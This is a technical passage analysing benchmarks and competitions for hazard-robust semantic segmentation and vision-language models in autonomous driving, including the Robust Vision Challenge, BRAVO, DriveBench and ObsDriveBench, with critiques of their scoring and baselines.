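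How sure the system should be before it brakes depends on the two kinds of harm. If $p$ is the probability that the obstacle is real, $H$ the harm of hitting it and $B$ the harm of braking for nothing, braking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{B}{H + B}$$

If hitting the object would be 20 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake at any probability above 4.8%. For a plastic bag, $H$ is close to zero, so the car should hardly ever brake hard, even when the bag is certainly there. The system therefore needs calibrated probabilities and some estimate of whether the object is solid, and a high AP guarantees neither. A few false alarms would be acceptable for responses milder than an emergency stop, such as slowing down early when something unclear appears far ahead.

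## Competitions that score one model on several hazard tests

A team that enters a single benchmark can choose its training images, class list and thresholds to suit that benchmark, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would do on other tests. Two competitions limited this tailoring. The Robust Vision Challenge, which ran in 2018, 2020 and 2022, scored one model on WildDash and several very different datasets. The BRAVO challenge of 2024 used only difficult street scenes, and also scored how well each network's confidence scores predicted its errors.

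### One model for every dataset

The 2020 Robust Vision Challenge tested semantic segmentation on seven datasets: Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas, KITTI, WildDash 2, VIPER (street scenes from a video game), ScanNet (indoor rooms) and ADE20K (everyday photographs). The 2022 edition dropped KITTI.

*Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's rules. Teams could train on any public data, but had to label every image with a single model that had fewer than 300 output classes. The model had to use the same class list for every image, and a fixed table translated those classes into the ones each benchmark used. The organisers ranked the entries on each dataset and combined the ranks.

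Models were also not allowed to recognise which dataset an image came from and switch to a specialised part. Networks readily learn to do this. Bevandić and colleagues trained one on seven datasets with a separate set of classes for each, so it had to choose between a "Cityscapes car" and a "Vistas car". On Cityscapes images, it assigned another dataset's class to 0.0% of pixels. The network had learned to recognise Cityscapes images, which does not help on a real road.

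One drawback of combining ranks is that a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 20 points. WildDash 2 was also the only hazard-aware benchmark of the six used in 2022, so a team could win the competition while doing rather poorly on hazards.

### Combining labels that disagree

Training on several datasets is difficult because their labels conflict. A pickup is a truck in VIPER, a car in Vistas and a van in ADE20K. *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) explains that if one dataset labels a person on a motorbike "rider" and another labels them "motorcyclist", the network gets contradictory training signals from identical images. The paper's model, UniSeg, avoids the conflict by ignoring any class that the image's dataset doesn't have.

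Bevandić and colleagues instead split the labels into the smallest classes needed, such as car, van, pickup and truck. The probability of the Vistas label "car" is then a sum:

$$P(\text{Vistas car}) = P(\text{car}) + P(\text{van}) + P(\text{pickup})$$

If the network gives these classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the Vistas label has their sum, 0.9, and training doesn't penalise the network for giving "pickup" the highest probability. VIPER's label "truck" covers trucks and pickups, so "pickup" is the only class that agrees with both datasets. The network can therefore learn it even though neither dataset labels it separately. In a test on Cityscapes, the researchers merged the label for cars with those for buses and trucks in half of the images, and with those for bicycles and motorcycles in the other half. The network reached an IoU of 93.6% for cars, compared with 94.4% after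 training on the original labels.

Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *MSeg*, took a more laborious route. They combined seven datasets with 316 classes between them into one list of 194, and paid online workers to relabel more than 220,000 object masks, which took 1.34 years of working time. None of the training images came from WildDash, so its 70 public validation images could serve as a test:

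| Training images | mIoU on WildDash's public validation images |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 30.1 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 38.2 |
| ADE20K | 38.6 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 41.2 |
| BDD100K | 52.2 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 55.4 |
| All seven, merging only classes with the same name | 55.9 |
| All seven, unified class list | 62.7 |
| All seven, unified class list and relabelled masks | 62.0 |

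The seventh dataset, SUN RGB-D, shows only indoor scenes, and a network trained on it alone scored 1.9. Simply pooling all seven datasets was hardly better than using Vistas alone, whereas the unified list added almost seven points. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, because the network trained on the simple merge got no credit when it identified an object correctly but under a different name. Relabelling the masks improved the average over all the project's test datasets but not the WildDash score. The difference of 0.7 points on WildDash could easily be chance, because the test used only 70 images.

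On the hidden WildDash 1 test, including its negative test cases, the MSeg model ranked first with 48.3. The next entry, from Bevandić's group, scored 46.9 and had trained on WildDash's public images. The best earlier entry that hadn't used them scored 39.0. This is good evidence that a network can do comparatively well on unfamiliar hazard images if its training data is large and varied enough. But the hidden test had only 141 ordinary images, so a lead of 1.4 points is weak evidence for the order of the top two.

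The same model came second in semantic segmentation at the 2020 Robust Vision Challenge without retraining. There were only two valid entries, according to Bevandić and colleagues, whose network won, though Lambert and colleagues call the result surprising.

The two class lists also affected the result. MSeg counts vans as cars and has no class for the car's own bonnet, while WildDash 2 scores both separately. MSeg scored 34.7 on WildDash 2, against the winner's 42.3. (Bevandić and colleagues give 35.2 and 45.4 for what appear to be the same entries.) On Vistas, where MSeg had merged 19 of the 65 classes, it lost 34.2 to 40.4. When Lambert and colleagues left out those 19 classes, MSeg led 48.3 to 43.5. They didn't repeat the calculation for WildDash 2, so how much of the gap there reflects the hazards is unclear. The winner had also trained on WildDash 2's public frames.

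### The 2022 entries on WildDash 2

*1st Place Solution of The Robust Vision Challenge 2022 Semantic Segmentation Track* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the next winner, which was trained on nine datasets using 64 graphics processors for about 35 hours. *An Empirical Study on Multi-Domain Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes the runner-up, which was trained on only the six competition datasets. Its training took two and a half days on four processors of the same type, about a ninth of the winner's computing time. The table compares the two with a network that Bevandić and colleagues submitted after the 2020 deadline.

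| Test set | Late 2020 entry | 2022 winner | 2022 runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 30.8 | 43.5 | 39.1 |
| Cityscapes | 77.9 | 82.0 | 79.8 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 44.6 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| ScanNet | 53.9 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| VIPER | 64.6 | 69.8 | 66.5 |
| WildDash 2 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 48.5 |

Xiao and colleagues' winning model scored lower than the runner-up on WildDash 2, although they state that it ranked first on all six benchmarks. It scored 10.7 points higher than the late 2020 entry on Vistas and 12.7 points higher on ADE20K, but only 0.7 points higher on WildDash 2. Better networks and far more computing power raised the scores on conventional datasets much more than the score on the hazard test.

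Bevandić and colleagues list the parts of the WildDash 2 scores separately:

| Model | Overall | Ordinary frames | Negative test cases | Average hazard impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSeg | 35.2 | 38.7 | 24.7 | −12% |
| UniSeg | 39.4 | 41.7 | 34.8 | −13% |
| Late 2020 entry | 46.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 | −8% |
| 2022 winner | 47.5 | 50.8 | 34.4 | −8% |
| 2022 runner-up | 48.5 | 51.2 | 40.8 | −8% |
| 2022 entry by Bevandić's group | 46.9 | 51.6 | 29.0 | −6% |

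Liu and colleagues' model placed first on WildDash 2, and its main advantage was on the negative test cases. On ordinary frames, it scored only 0.4 points above the competition's overall winner and 0.4 below the entry from Bevandić's group. Liu and colleagues, however, credit their first place to robustness in unusual and difficult road scenes.

MSeg and UniSeg, the two models that hadn't trained on WildDash 2, lost an average of 12% and 13% per hazard, while the other four lost 6% to 8%. This fits the WildDash group's finding that training on its frames reduces the impacts. But a much weaker entry, which scored 35.7 on ordinary frames, also had an average impact of −8%. The average covers ten hazards, so an engineer would need the individual impacts to know whether −8% means a loss of 8% from each hazard or 40% from two and none from the rest.

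The competition requires one model to label indoor scenes as well, and training for this lowered scores on driving images. Liu and colleagues added the training datasets one at a time and measured the score on WildDash 2's validation images. Their largest network scored 65.2 after training on Cityscapes and WildDash 2, and 66.9 once Vistas and VIPER were included. After they added ADE20K and ScanNet, its score fell to 65.1. A smaller convolutional network, DeepLabv3+, fell from 61.9 to 58.4 at the same stage.

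They conclude that a network with more capacity handles such a mixture better. This holds for their Vistas results, but on WildDash 2 a much smaller version of their network lost 1.4 points, slightly less than the 1.8 lost by the large one, so the type of network may matter more than its size. They also tried five published techniques meant to help a network generalise across datasets. All five lowered the WildDash 2 score, from 57.9 to between 37.6 and 57.0.

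### BRAVO's six test sets

The BRAVO challenge was organised by valeo.ai, the research laboratory of a car-parts maker, and received nearly 100 submissions. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe its six subsets:

| Subset | Content |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Real streets in fog, rain and snow and at night |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real scenes with unknown objects |
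| Synrain | 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens |
| Synflare | 308 Cityscapes images with artificial light flares |
| Out-of-context | 329 Cityscapes images with random backgrounds |
| Synobjs | 656 Cityscapes images with artificial objects of 26 unknown kinds |

Teams in Track 1 could use only Cityscapes for training. Teams in Track 2 could choose from seven driving datasets, including Vistas, BDD100K and WildDash 2. Both tracks allowed *pretraining*, in which a network first learns from other images. A network "trained only on Cityscapes" therefore learned its street labels from that dataset alone, but may have processed other images during pretraining.

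The four artificial subsets all come from the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Apart from the added rain, flares, objects or backgrounds, they show the same kind of street as the training set, taken with the same cameras. This makes them a good test of the added hazard, but they cannot also test how a network performs in an unfamiliar country.

### Calibration

Every BRAVO entry had to give a class and a confidence for each pixel. The usual measure of *calibration*, the agreement between the stated confidence and how often the network is right, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups pixels by confidence and averages the gaps:

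$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|a_b - c_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pixels in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of pixels, $a_b$ is the share of pixels in the group that the network labelled correctly, and $c_b$ is its average confidence across the group.

Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels. For 800 of them its confidence is 95%, and it gets 720 (90%) right. For the other 200 its confidence is 60%, and it gets 80 (40%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the pixels, so it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percentage points.

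A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. The network in the example gets 800 of its 1,000 pixels right, so if it gave every pixel a confidence of 80%, its ECE would be zero. But a car couldn't use those confidences to decide which parts of the image to distrust.

BRAVO therefore also scores how well confidence separates the pixels a network classified correctly from those it got wrong. One measure is a false-positive rate, as in the tests for unknown objects. It sets the confidence threshold so that the network accepts 95% of its correct pixels, then counts the share of wrong pixels that it also accepts. Another, AUPR-Error, is the average precision for finding wrong pixels when pixels are ranked from least to most confident.

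The entry Ensemble C, which averages three networks, shows how different these abilities are. It accepted 34.7% of its wrong pixels at that threshold, less than the winner's 38.8%. But its ECE was 52.7%, against the winner's 2.0%, presumably because its confidences were far too low. Raising them all without changing their order would correct most of this calibration error. If that brought the ECE down to 2%, a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that its score for known classes would rise by about nine points and pass the winner's.

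### The BRAVO index

The index combines two scores. The score for known classes is the harmonic mean of mIoU and five measures of confidence, after reversing ECE and the false-positive rate so that higher is better. The score for unknown objects is the harmonic mean of three measures of whether the network is less confident on pixels that show such objects. The index is the harmonic mean of the two. For the winner, which scored 69.8 and 88.1, it is

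$$\frac{2 \times 69.8 \times 88.1}{69.8 + 88.1} = 77.9$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. PhyFea, an entry that penalises physically impossible layouts during training, scored 66.3 for known classes, close to the winner, but 22.5 for unknown objects. Its index, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 33.6, while an ordinary average would be 44.4. The harmonic mean is reasonable because a car needs both abilities, but it does not account for how often each kind of failure would cause an accident.

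| Entry | Track | Known classes | Unknown objects | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD | 1 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| InternImage-OOD | 2 | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| PixOOD with ResNet-101 | 1 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble C | 1 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| PixOOD | 2 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| SegFormer-B5 (organisers' baseline) | 1 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |

The winning network came from Eindhoven University of Technology and is described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024). The team started from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a very large image collection without human labels. They added a single layer to turn its output into classes, then trained the whole network on Cityscapes.

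The winning entry led Track 1 by 16.7 points in the organisers' table. Kerssies and colleagues give the lead as 10.1 points because they also count an entry missing from that table, with an index of 67.8. The lead over the listed runner-up comes mostly from unknown objects (88.1 against 64.0), and the lead over the unlisted entry mostly from known classes (69.8 against 57.1). On the visual hazards, another unlisted entry, "Model selection", scored slightly lower than the winner on ACDC (66.6 against 67.3) but higher on artificial raindrops (76.4 against 73.9) and artificial flares (77.7 against 72.7). These subset scores also combine mIoU with the confidence measures.

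### The effect of pretraining

The Eindhoven team tested several versions of its network, which makes it possible to change one part at a time:

| Pretraining and network size | Final layers | mIoU | Wrong pixels accepted | Known classes | Unknown objects | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, small | Linear | 44.9 | 54.2% | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| DINOv2, small | Linear | 66.5 | 44.3% | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
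| DINOv2, large (winner) | Linear | 76.7 | 38.8% | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2, giant | Linear | 77.6 | 37.6% | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2, giant | Mask2Former | 78.2 | 63.6% | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |

The DeiT III and DINOv2 networks are the same size and were trained on the same Cityscapes labels, but DeiT III was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which is much smaller than DINOv2's collection. Switching to DINOv2 raised the index by 15.8 points and the mIoU by 21.6. DINOv2 was also pretrained without labels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that method from the effect of more images. The benefit varied with the hazard. The combined score rose from 58.8 to 66.9 on ACDC but fell from 71.4 to 70.6 on artificial flares.

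A good pretrained model doesn't guarantee a good result. Two versions of PixOOD in Track 1 also used DINOv2, but their indices were only 53.5 and 59.4. They did well on unknown objects (79.1 and 83.5) but poorly on known classes. A larger model doesn't always do better either, since the giant version of DINOv2 had a lower index than the large one.

The last row of the table is the most instructive for anyone who chooses networks by mIoU, because the version with the highest mIoU had confidences that were less useful for finding errors than those of a simpler version. It added Mask2Former, a more elaborate set of final layers, and had an mIoU of 78.2. It was also the best at detecting unknown objects. But at the threshold that keeps 95% of its correct pixels, it accepted 63.6% of its wrong ones, compared with 37.6% for the same pretrained network with a linear layer. Its AUPR-Error was 23.2,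 compared with 39.3. AUPR-Error tends to fall as a network makes fewer errors, because rare errors are harder to find, but the two networks had nearly the same mIoU. Mask2Former's design must therefore be responsible for most of the difference, at least when its confidences are not adjusted, as in the team's tests.

A network can thus have low confidence about a mattress on the road and still have fairly high confidence about a kerb it has put in the wrong place. Across all submissions to the competition, the scores for known classes and unknown objects had almost no relationship (correlation −0.05). Submissions from one team are often variants of one network, so they are not independent, but the correlation gives no reason to use one score as a substitute for the other.

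### Artificial and real hazards

Vu and colleagues also correlated the submissions' scores across subsets. Scores on ACDC's real rain had a correlation of 0.80 with scores on artificial raindrops and 0.94 with scores on artificial flares. Networks that do well on the artificial images therefore tend to do well on real images of bad weather, which supports using artificial images to compare networks.

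It is less clear that each artificial test measures the hazard it imitates. Scores with artificial raindrops correlated more strongly with scores in real fog (0.88) than with scores in real rain. Most of these tests seem to reflect a general robustness that helps in several conditions. Night scores correlated less strongly with scores in the other three ACDC conditions (0.72 to 0.80) than those did with one another (0.92 to 0.97), so a good result in snow predicts performance at night less reliably than performance in fog or rain. SegmentMeIfYouCan scores were almost uncorrelated with scores in fog, rain and snow.

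### More training datasets

Vu and colleagues say their most surprising finding was that access to more training datasets did not improve the results. The best index in Track 2 was 62.6, far below the 77.9 of Track 1. But the Eindhoven network, which scored the 77.9, isn't in the Track 2 results, so comparing the two scores mostly compares different pretrained models. Without that network, the best Track 1 index in the organisers' table is 61.2.

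Two teams entered both tracks. PixOOD's score rose from 59.4 to 60.8 when it was trained on BDD100K as well as Cityscapes. It did better on known classes but worse on unknown objects. The score of McGill University's ensemble fell from 61.1 to 58.8, but the team had also changed which networks it contained.

This is weak evidence against varied training data. The MSeg results favor varied data, with mIoU on WildDash at 30.1 after training on Cityscapes and 62.0 after training on all seven datasets. The choice of test images probably explains much of the contrast, because four of BRAVO's six subsets are altered Cityscapes images, for which Cityscapes is already the ideal training set. It would be fairer to train the Eindhoven network on Vistas and WildDash 2 as well, then test it on streets outside Europe. The BRAVO results date from 2024, so newer pretrained models may have changed the relative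 value of pretraining and street labels.

### Keeping a leaderboard useful

A hidden test set becomes less useful as people submit to it, because they keep what scores well. WildDash therefore accepts only three submissions in total and doesn't let anyone replace one later. If three equally good versions of a network differ only by chance, the best score will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their true level, compared with 2.5 for 100 versions. With a standard deviation of half a point, that is 0.4 points for three versions and 1.25 for 100. Several of the gaps between the 2022 entries were no larger than 0.4 points.

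The rules allow any use of the public WildDash 2 frames for training. They forbid training on the benchmark frames, even without labels, and the organisers can ban a user or an institute for doing so. The public training frames changed what the leaderboard measures. The first edition had no training set, so a high score was evidence that a network could handle unfamiliar images, provided the team had not used the 70 validation images. A high score on WildDash 2 may come from a network trained on thousands of frames collected in the same search. Both kinds of result are useful, but an entry's name and rank don't show which kind it is.

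Some rules also depend on trust. Participants download the benchmark frames, and the website lists the frame numbers of the negative test cases because people kept reporting them as broken. A dishonest team could mark those frames as void by hand. BRAVO made such cheating easier to detect by requiring teams to publish their models and code.

The other difficulty is a lack of entries. In April 2026, WildDash's panoptic leaderboard had three:

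| Entry | PQ, ordinary frames | PQ, negative test cases | Coverage | Particles | Windscreen | Underexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seamseg_rvcsubset | 32.4% | 15.1% | −23% | −22% | −39% | −24% |
| seamseg_mvd_ps | 32.1% | 13.4% | −18% | −42% | −39% | −28% |
| EffPS_b1bs4_RVC | 28.2% | 11.2% | −9% | −29% | −33% | −20% |

The windscreen hazard lowered all three networks' scores by at least a third. That drop is more informative than the ranking, which means very little with only three entries. The table also omits the best known result, a PQ of 42.2% on the benchmark by the strongest network in the WildDash 2 paper.

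The second entry seems, from its name, to be the same type of network as the one trained only on Mapillary Vistas in that paper. If so, its coverage impact is −18% on the leaderboard but −46.6% in the paper. Different settings or a change in the scoring could explain the difference.

WildDash also archives results that have been stable for more than a few months, so that the same teams can submit new algorithms. A short list may mean that older entries have been archived or that few people took part. Either way, the current table alone doesn't show how a new network compares with all earlier ones.

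## Question-and-answer tests of vision-language models in hazardous scenes

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In a typical design, one network divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A second network converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and question together and writes an answer. Given a photograph of a snowy junction and the question "Should the driver slow down?", a VLM might answer yes, because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a bus, whereas a segmentation network would only label the pedestrian's pixels.

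Developers hope that VLMs can explain a car's decisions, deal with unusual scenes and help with planning. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) presents a driving VLM, which its developers tested on five public question sets covering spatial judgement, locating objects, driving decisions and traffic risk. As *Vision and Language* (2026) points out, such tests usually check whether answers are correct or consistent, which doesn't show that a car would brake or yield more safely.

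### How the tests grade answers

Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are easy to grade because the grader only has to check whether the answer matches the correct option. Open answers are harder to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Older measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer can score well. For example, "the car should turn left" and "the car should turn right" share four of their five words.

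Many researchers use a second language model to judge answers. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, uses exact matching for multiple-choice questions and a GPT-4 judge for open ones. A judge can recognise a correct answer in different words, but its grade depends on its instructions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same answer scored 86 out of 100 when the judge had only a marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

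A model's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and always choosing the most common answer can do much better. In DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions, "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next movement, so a program that always gave this answer would get those questions right without processing any images.

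### DriveBench and the missing image

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to find out how much VLMs depend on the image. It has 1,261 questions about 200 DriveLM frames that were chosen to balance the answers. The questions cover what objects are doing, what they will do next, how the car should respond and how the car itself is moving. The researchers tested 12 models on the original images, on 15 digitally corrupted versions (including fog, darkness, water splashes and lost frames), and on black images, which left the models with only the text.

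The table gives the multiple-choice accuracy, in percent, of the seven models that Xie and colleagues compare on this measure. The perception questions have three options and the behaviour questions have four.

| Model | Perception, clear image | Perception, black image | Behaviour, clear image | Behaviour, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
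| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

On perception, four models did about as well without the image as with it, while the other three lost 20 to 37 points. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could easily explain the small changes. People scored 93.3% on perception with clear images and much lower with corrupted ones.

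The questions name the camera and give the object's position in its image, from which a model can often guess how a vehicle is moving. Balancing the answers also doesn't seem to have removed the advantage of always giving the most common answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" throughout the corrupted images and scored 50.0% with and without a picture, which suggests that this is the right answer to about half the perception questions. If so, GPT-4o's 59% is only nine points better than a fixed answer.

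Equal scores don't prove that a model ignored the image, because it may have given different answers and got the same number right. GPT-4o's behaviour score was close to the 25% expected from guessing even with a clear image, so it had little room to fall. The black images reveal a failure of measurement, because if a model can score 59% from the question alone, the same score in fog can't show whether it recognised anything in the image.

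A large drop in accuracy can also be a good sign. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL scored below chance on perception with black images, perhaps because they often declined to choose an option. Declining would be the right response to a black image, but it is scored as a mistake.

The open questions have the same problem. The judge gave GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do 75.8 points with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any street. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in DriveBench, because Xie and colleagues preferred examples that it could interpret correctly.

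### Newer models and better controls

The models in DriveBench are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can also do well without images. *MIRAGE* (2026) calculates a "mirage-score" by dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On DriveBench's perception questions, GPT-4o's score would be 101% and the larger Qwen2-VL's would be 39%. The study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on general visual benchmarks, and the score was above 50% in every case. Guessing accounts for part of the score, since a model with 50% accuracy on four-option questions with images would get a mirage-score of 50% by guessing without them.

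Training may encourage models to answer even when an image is missing or mismatched. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains that training data never contain such cases, so a model has no examples to learn to decline from. In the study's ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. Each test therefore needs its own control without images, because results from other subjects don't carry over.

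*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with yes/no questions about 108 BDD100K images, most of which show bad weather or night. PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both 66.7% accurate overall. PaliGemma got about two thirds right whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", while SmolVLM got 85.8% right when it was "no" and only 43.8% when it was "yes". If the question is whether a hazard requires slowing down, SmolVLM's errors are mostly "no" answers when the hazard does require it.

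Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear images and counted how often a model's answer changed. The share of answers that changed ranged from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. They treat a higher share as better, but fog shouldn't change the answer to every question. A model that changed its answers at random would look very sensitive, so the test should also count how many changes were correct.

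*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking each question twice. The first version includes the camera views and moments needed for the answer, and the second leaves out something essential, so the model should decline to answer. The model passes only if it responds correctly both times.

Of five models, Gemma-4-12B did best. It answered 67.3% of the complete versions correctly and declined 69.5% of the incomplete ones, but passed only 44.4% of the pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of questions about motion correctly when it had the necessary images, but passed only 1.1% of those pairs because it almost always gave an answer, even when the images could not show whether the object was moving. Training on such pairs raised Gemma's overall pass rate to 81.2%, so a model can learn when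 to decline, at least for this kind of question. However, the incomplete versions only lack views or moments, and none of the images is blurred or foggy. Declining when a camera view is missing may be much easier than declining when thick fog hides the same thing.

### ObsDriveBench and what each sensor can detect

Fog affects a camera more than a radar, so whether an object is observable depends on the sensor. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each object separately for the camera, the laser scanner (lidar) and the radar. A grade of 2 means fully observable, 1 partly observable and 0 not observable. A car in fog might get 0 for the camera, 1 for the lidar and 2 for the radar.

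The benchmark has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions on about 1,300 moments from K-Radar, a dataset of real drives in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models receive the camera image and top-down maps of the lidar and radar readings. One group of questions covers the grades and whether the sensors agree, another covers positions and interactions, and a third covers risks, cautious actions and safe paths. The table shows average accuracy in percent for 15 existing models and for ObsDrive, which the researchers trained.

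| Model | Observability | Spatial | Decisions | Cautious action (part of decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 79.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.8 | 46.6 | 71.8 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 67.5 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 40.8 | 47.4 | 57.9 | 80.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.8 | 47.7 | 64.8 | 91.3 |
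| InternVL2.5-7B | 38.3 | 47.4 | 65.6 | 95.1 |
| Perception-R1-7B | 49.4 | 56.3 | 67.5 | 98.6 |
| R1-VL-7B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 68.6 | 96.9 |
| ReasonDrive | 41.3 | 76.8 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| ReCogDrive | 38.2 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 96.3 |
| DriveLMM-o1 | 38.9 | 47.7 | 65.8 | 93.7 |
| Dolphins | 36.1 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14.3 | 32.6 | 66.5 | 99.6 |
| ObsDrive | 65.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the last column that models detect the need for caution but not the danger itself. A simpler explanation is that the cautious option is nearly always correct and easy to recognise from its wording. Alpamayo-1.5 had the lowest observability score but still chose the right action 99.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for cautious actions stayed between 93.6% and 94.7% whichever combination of sensor images it received. Running the questions without any images would show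 how much of that score comes from the text.

The observability labels are also uncertain. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B drafted them, and Gemini-3.1-Pro revised them. The same models helped write the questions, which doctoral-level annotators then checked. This could favour Gemini, the best of the existing models in all three groups, although InternVL3-38B gained no obvious advantage. Even Gemini matched only 54.5% of the sensor grades, which it had helped to revise. Part of the gap may be because Gemini had three-dimensional object boxes while revising. The line between "partly" and "fully" observable may also be vague.

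In the table published by Yan and colleagues, only three of ten existing models judged observability best in normal weather, although the paper claims that most models did. GPT-5, for example, scored 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet. The table breaks down results by weather for 11 of the existing models, but the count here excludes Perception-R1. Its five weather scores must be a copying error, because they are identical to Alpamayo's and far below Perception-R1's own scores for each sensor. The scenes and correct answers differ between weather types, so the table can't isolate the effect of the weather.

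ObsDrive is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on questions like those in ObsDriveBench, which raised its observability score from 43.7% to 65.3%. On DriveBench it gained only 0.1 to 2.4 points over the original model, so much of the improvement seems to be specific to ObsDriveBench's questions and labels. Yan and colleagues caution that multiple-choice accuracy is not the same as performance in actual planning.

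### BD-HazardVLM

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. For each photograph, a model must report whether there is a major hazard, which of 12 categories it belongs to, whether the risk is immediate or latent (likely to emerge later), how severe it is and what the driver should do. The categories include low visibility and flooded roads, but most are driving hazards, such as a bus that hides pedestrians or a rickshaw in the car's path.

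The three models tested scored 88.0% to 89.2% on whether an image contained a hazard. Always answering "yes" would score 89.0%, because that share of the images contains one. On hazard category and timing, even the best model did worse than a constant answer would. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was best at identifying the category, with 38.2%, but always answering "rickshaw" would score 41.0%. InternVL3-8B was best on timing, with 12.4%, but always answering "latent" would score 80.8%. It was also the most accurate on severity, with 61.2%, although it recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases.

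Whether a risk is immediate or latent depends partly on how those terms are defined. A pedestrian beside a parked bus could reasonably count as either or both. MiniCPM-V-4.6 answered "both" for 283 images, an allowed option that the annotators never used, and scored 1.6%. One person labelled each image and two members of the same team reviewed the results, so we don't know how often independent annotators would agree. The failure on severe cases is harder to explain this way, although severity is also a judgement, made from a single frame without the car's speed.

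### A VLM as a slower observer

A VLM responds too slowly to steer a car, but it could monitor the scene in the background. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running a VLM once or twice a second alongside the main driving software. If it reports an anomaly, a backup system takes over. They tested Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on photographs of damaged and undamaged roads and on clips made for the British hazard perception test. The table shows the best version of the model for each test set. The versions differ in the numerical precision of their weights.

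| Measure | Road photographs, 4-bit version | Video, 16-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies found (recall) | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 82.8% | 37.8% |
| Precision if it flagged everything | 79.3% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy | 50.2% | 59.8% |
| Processing time | 0.80 s | 0.485 s |

The researchers set targets of at least 80% precision and 90% recall, and state that the system meets the precision target. It does so only on photographs, most of which show road damage, so flagging every photograph would give a precision within one percentage point of the target. On video, precision is below 40%. The 4-bit version can't replace the 16-bit one on video, because it found only 10.6% of the hazards.

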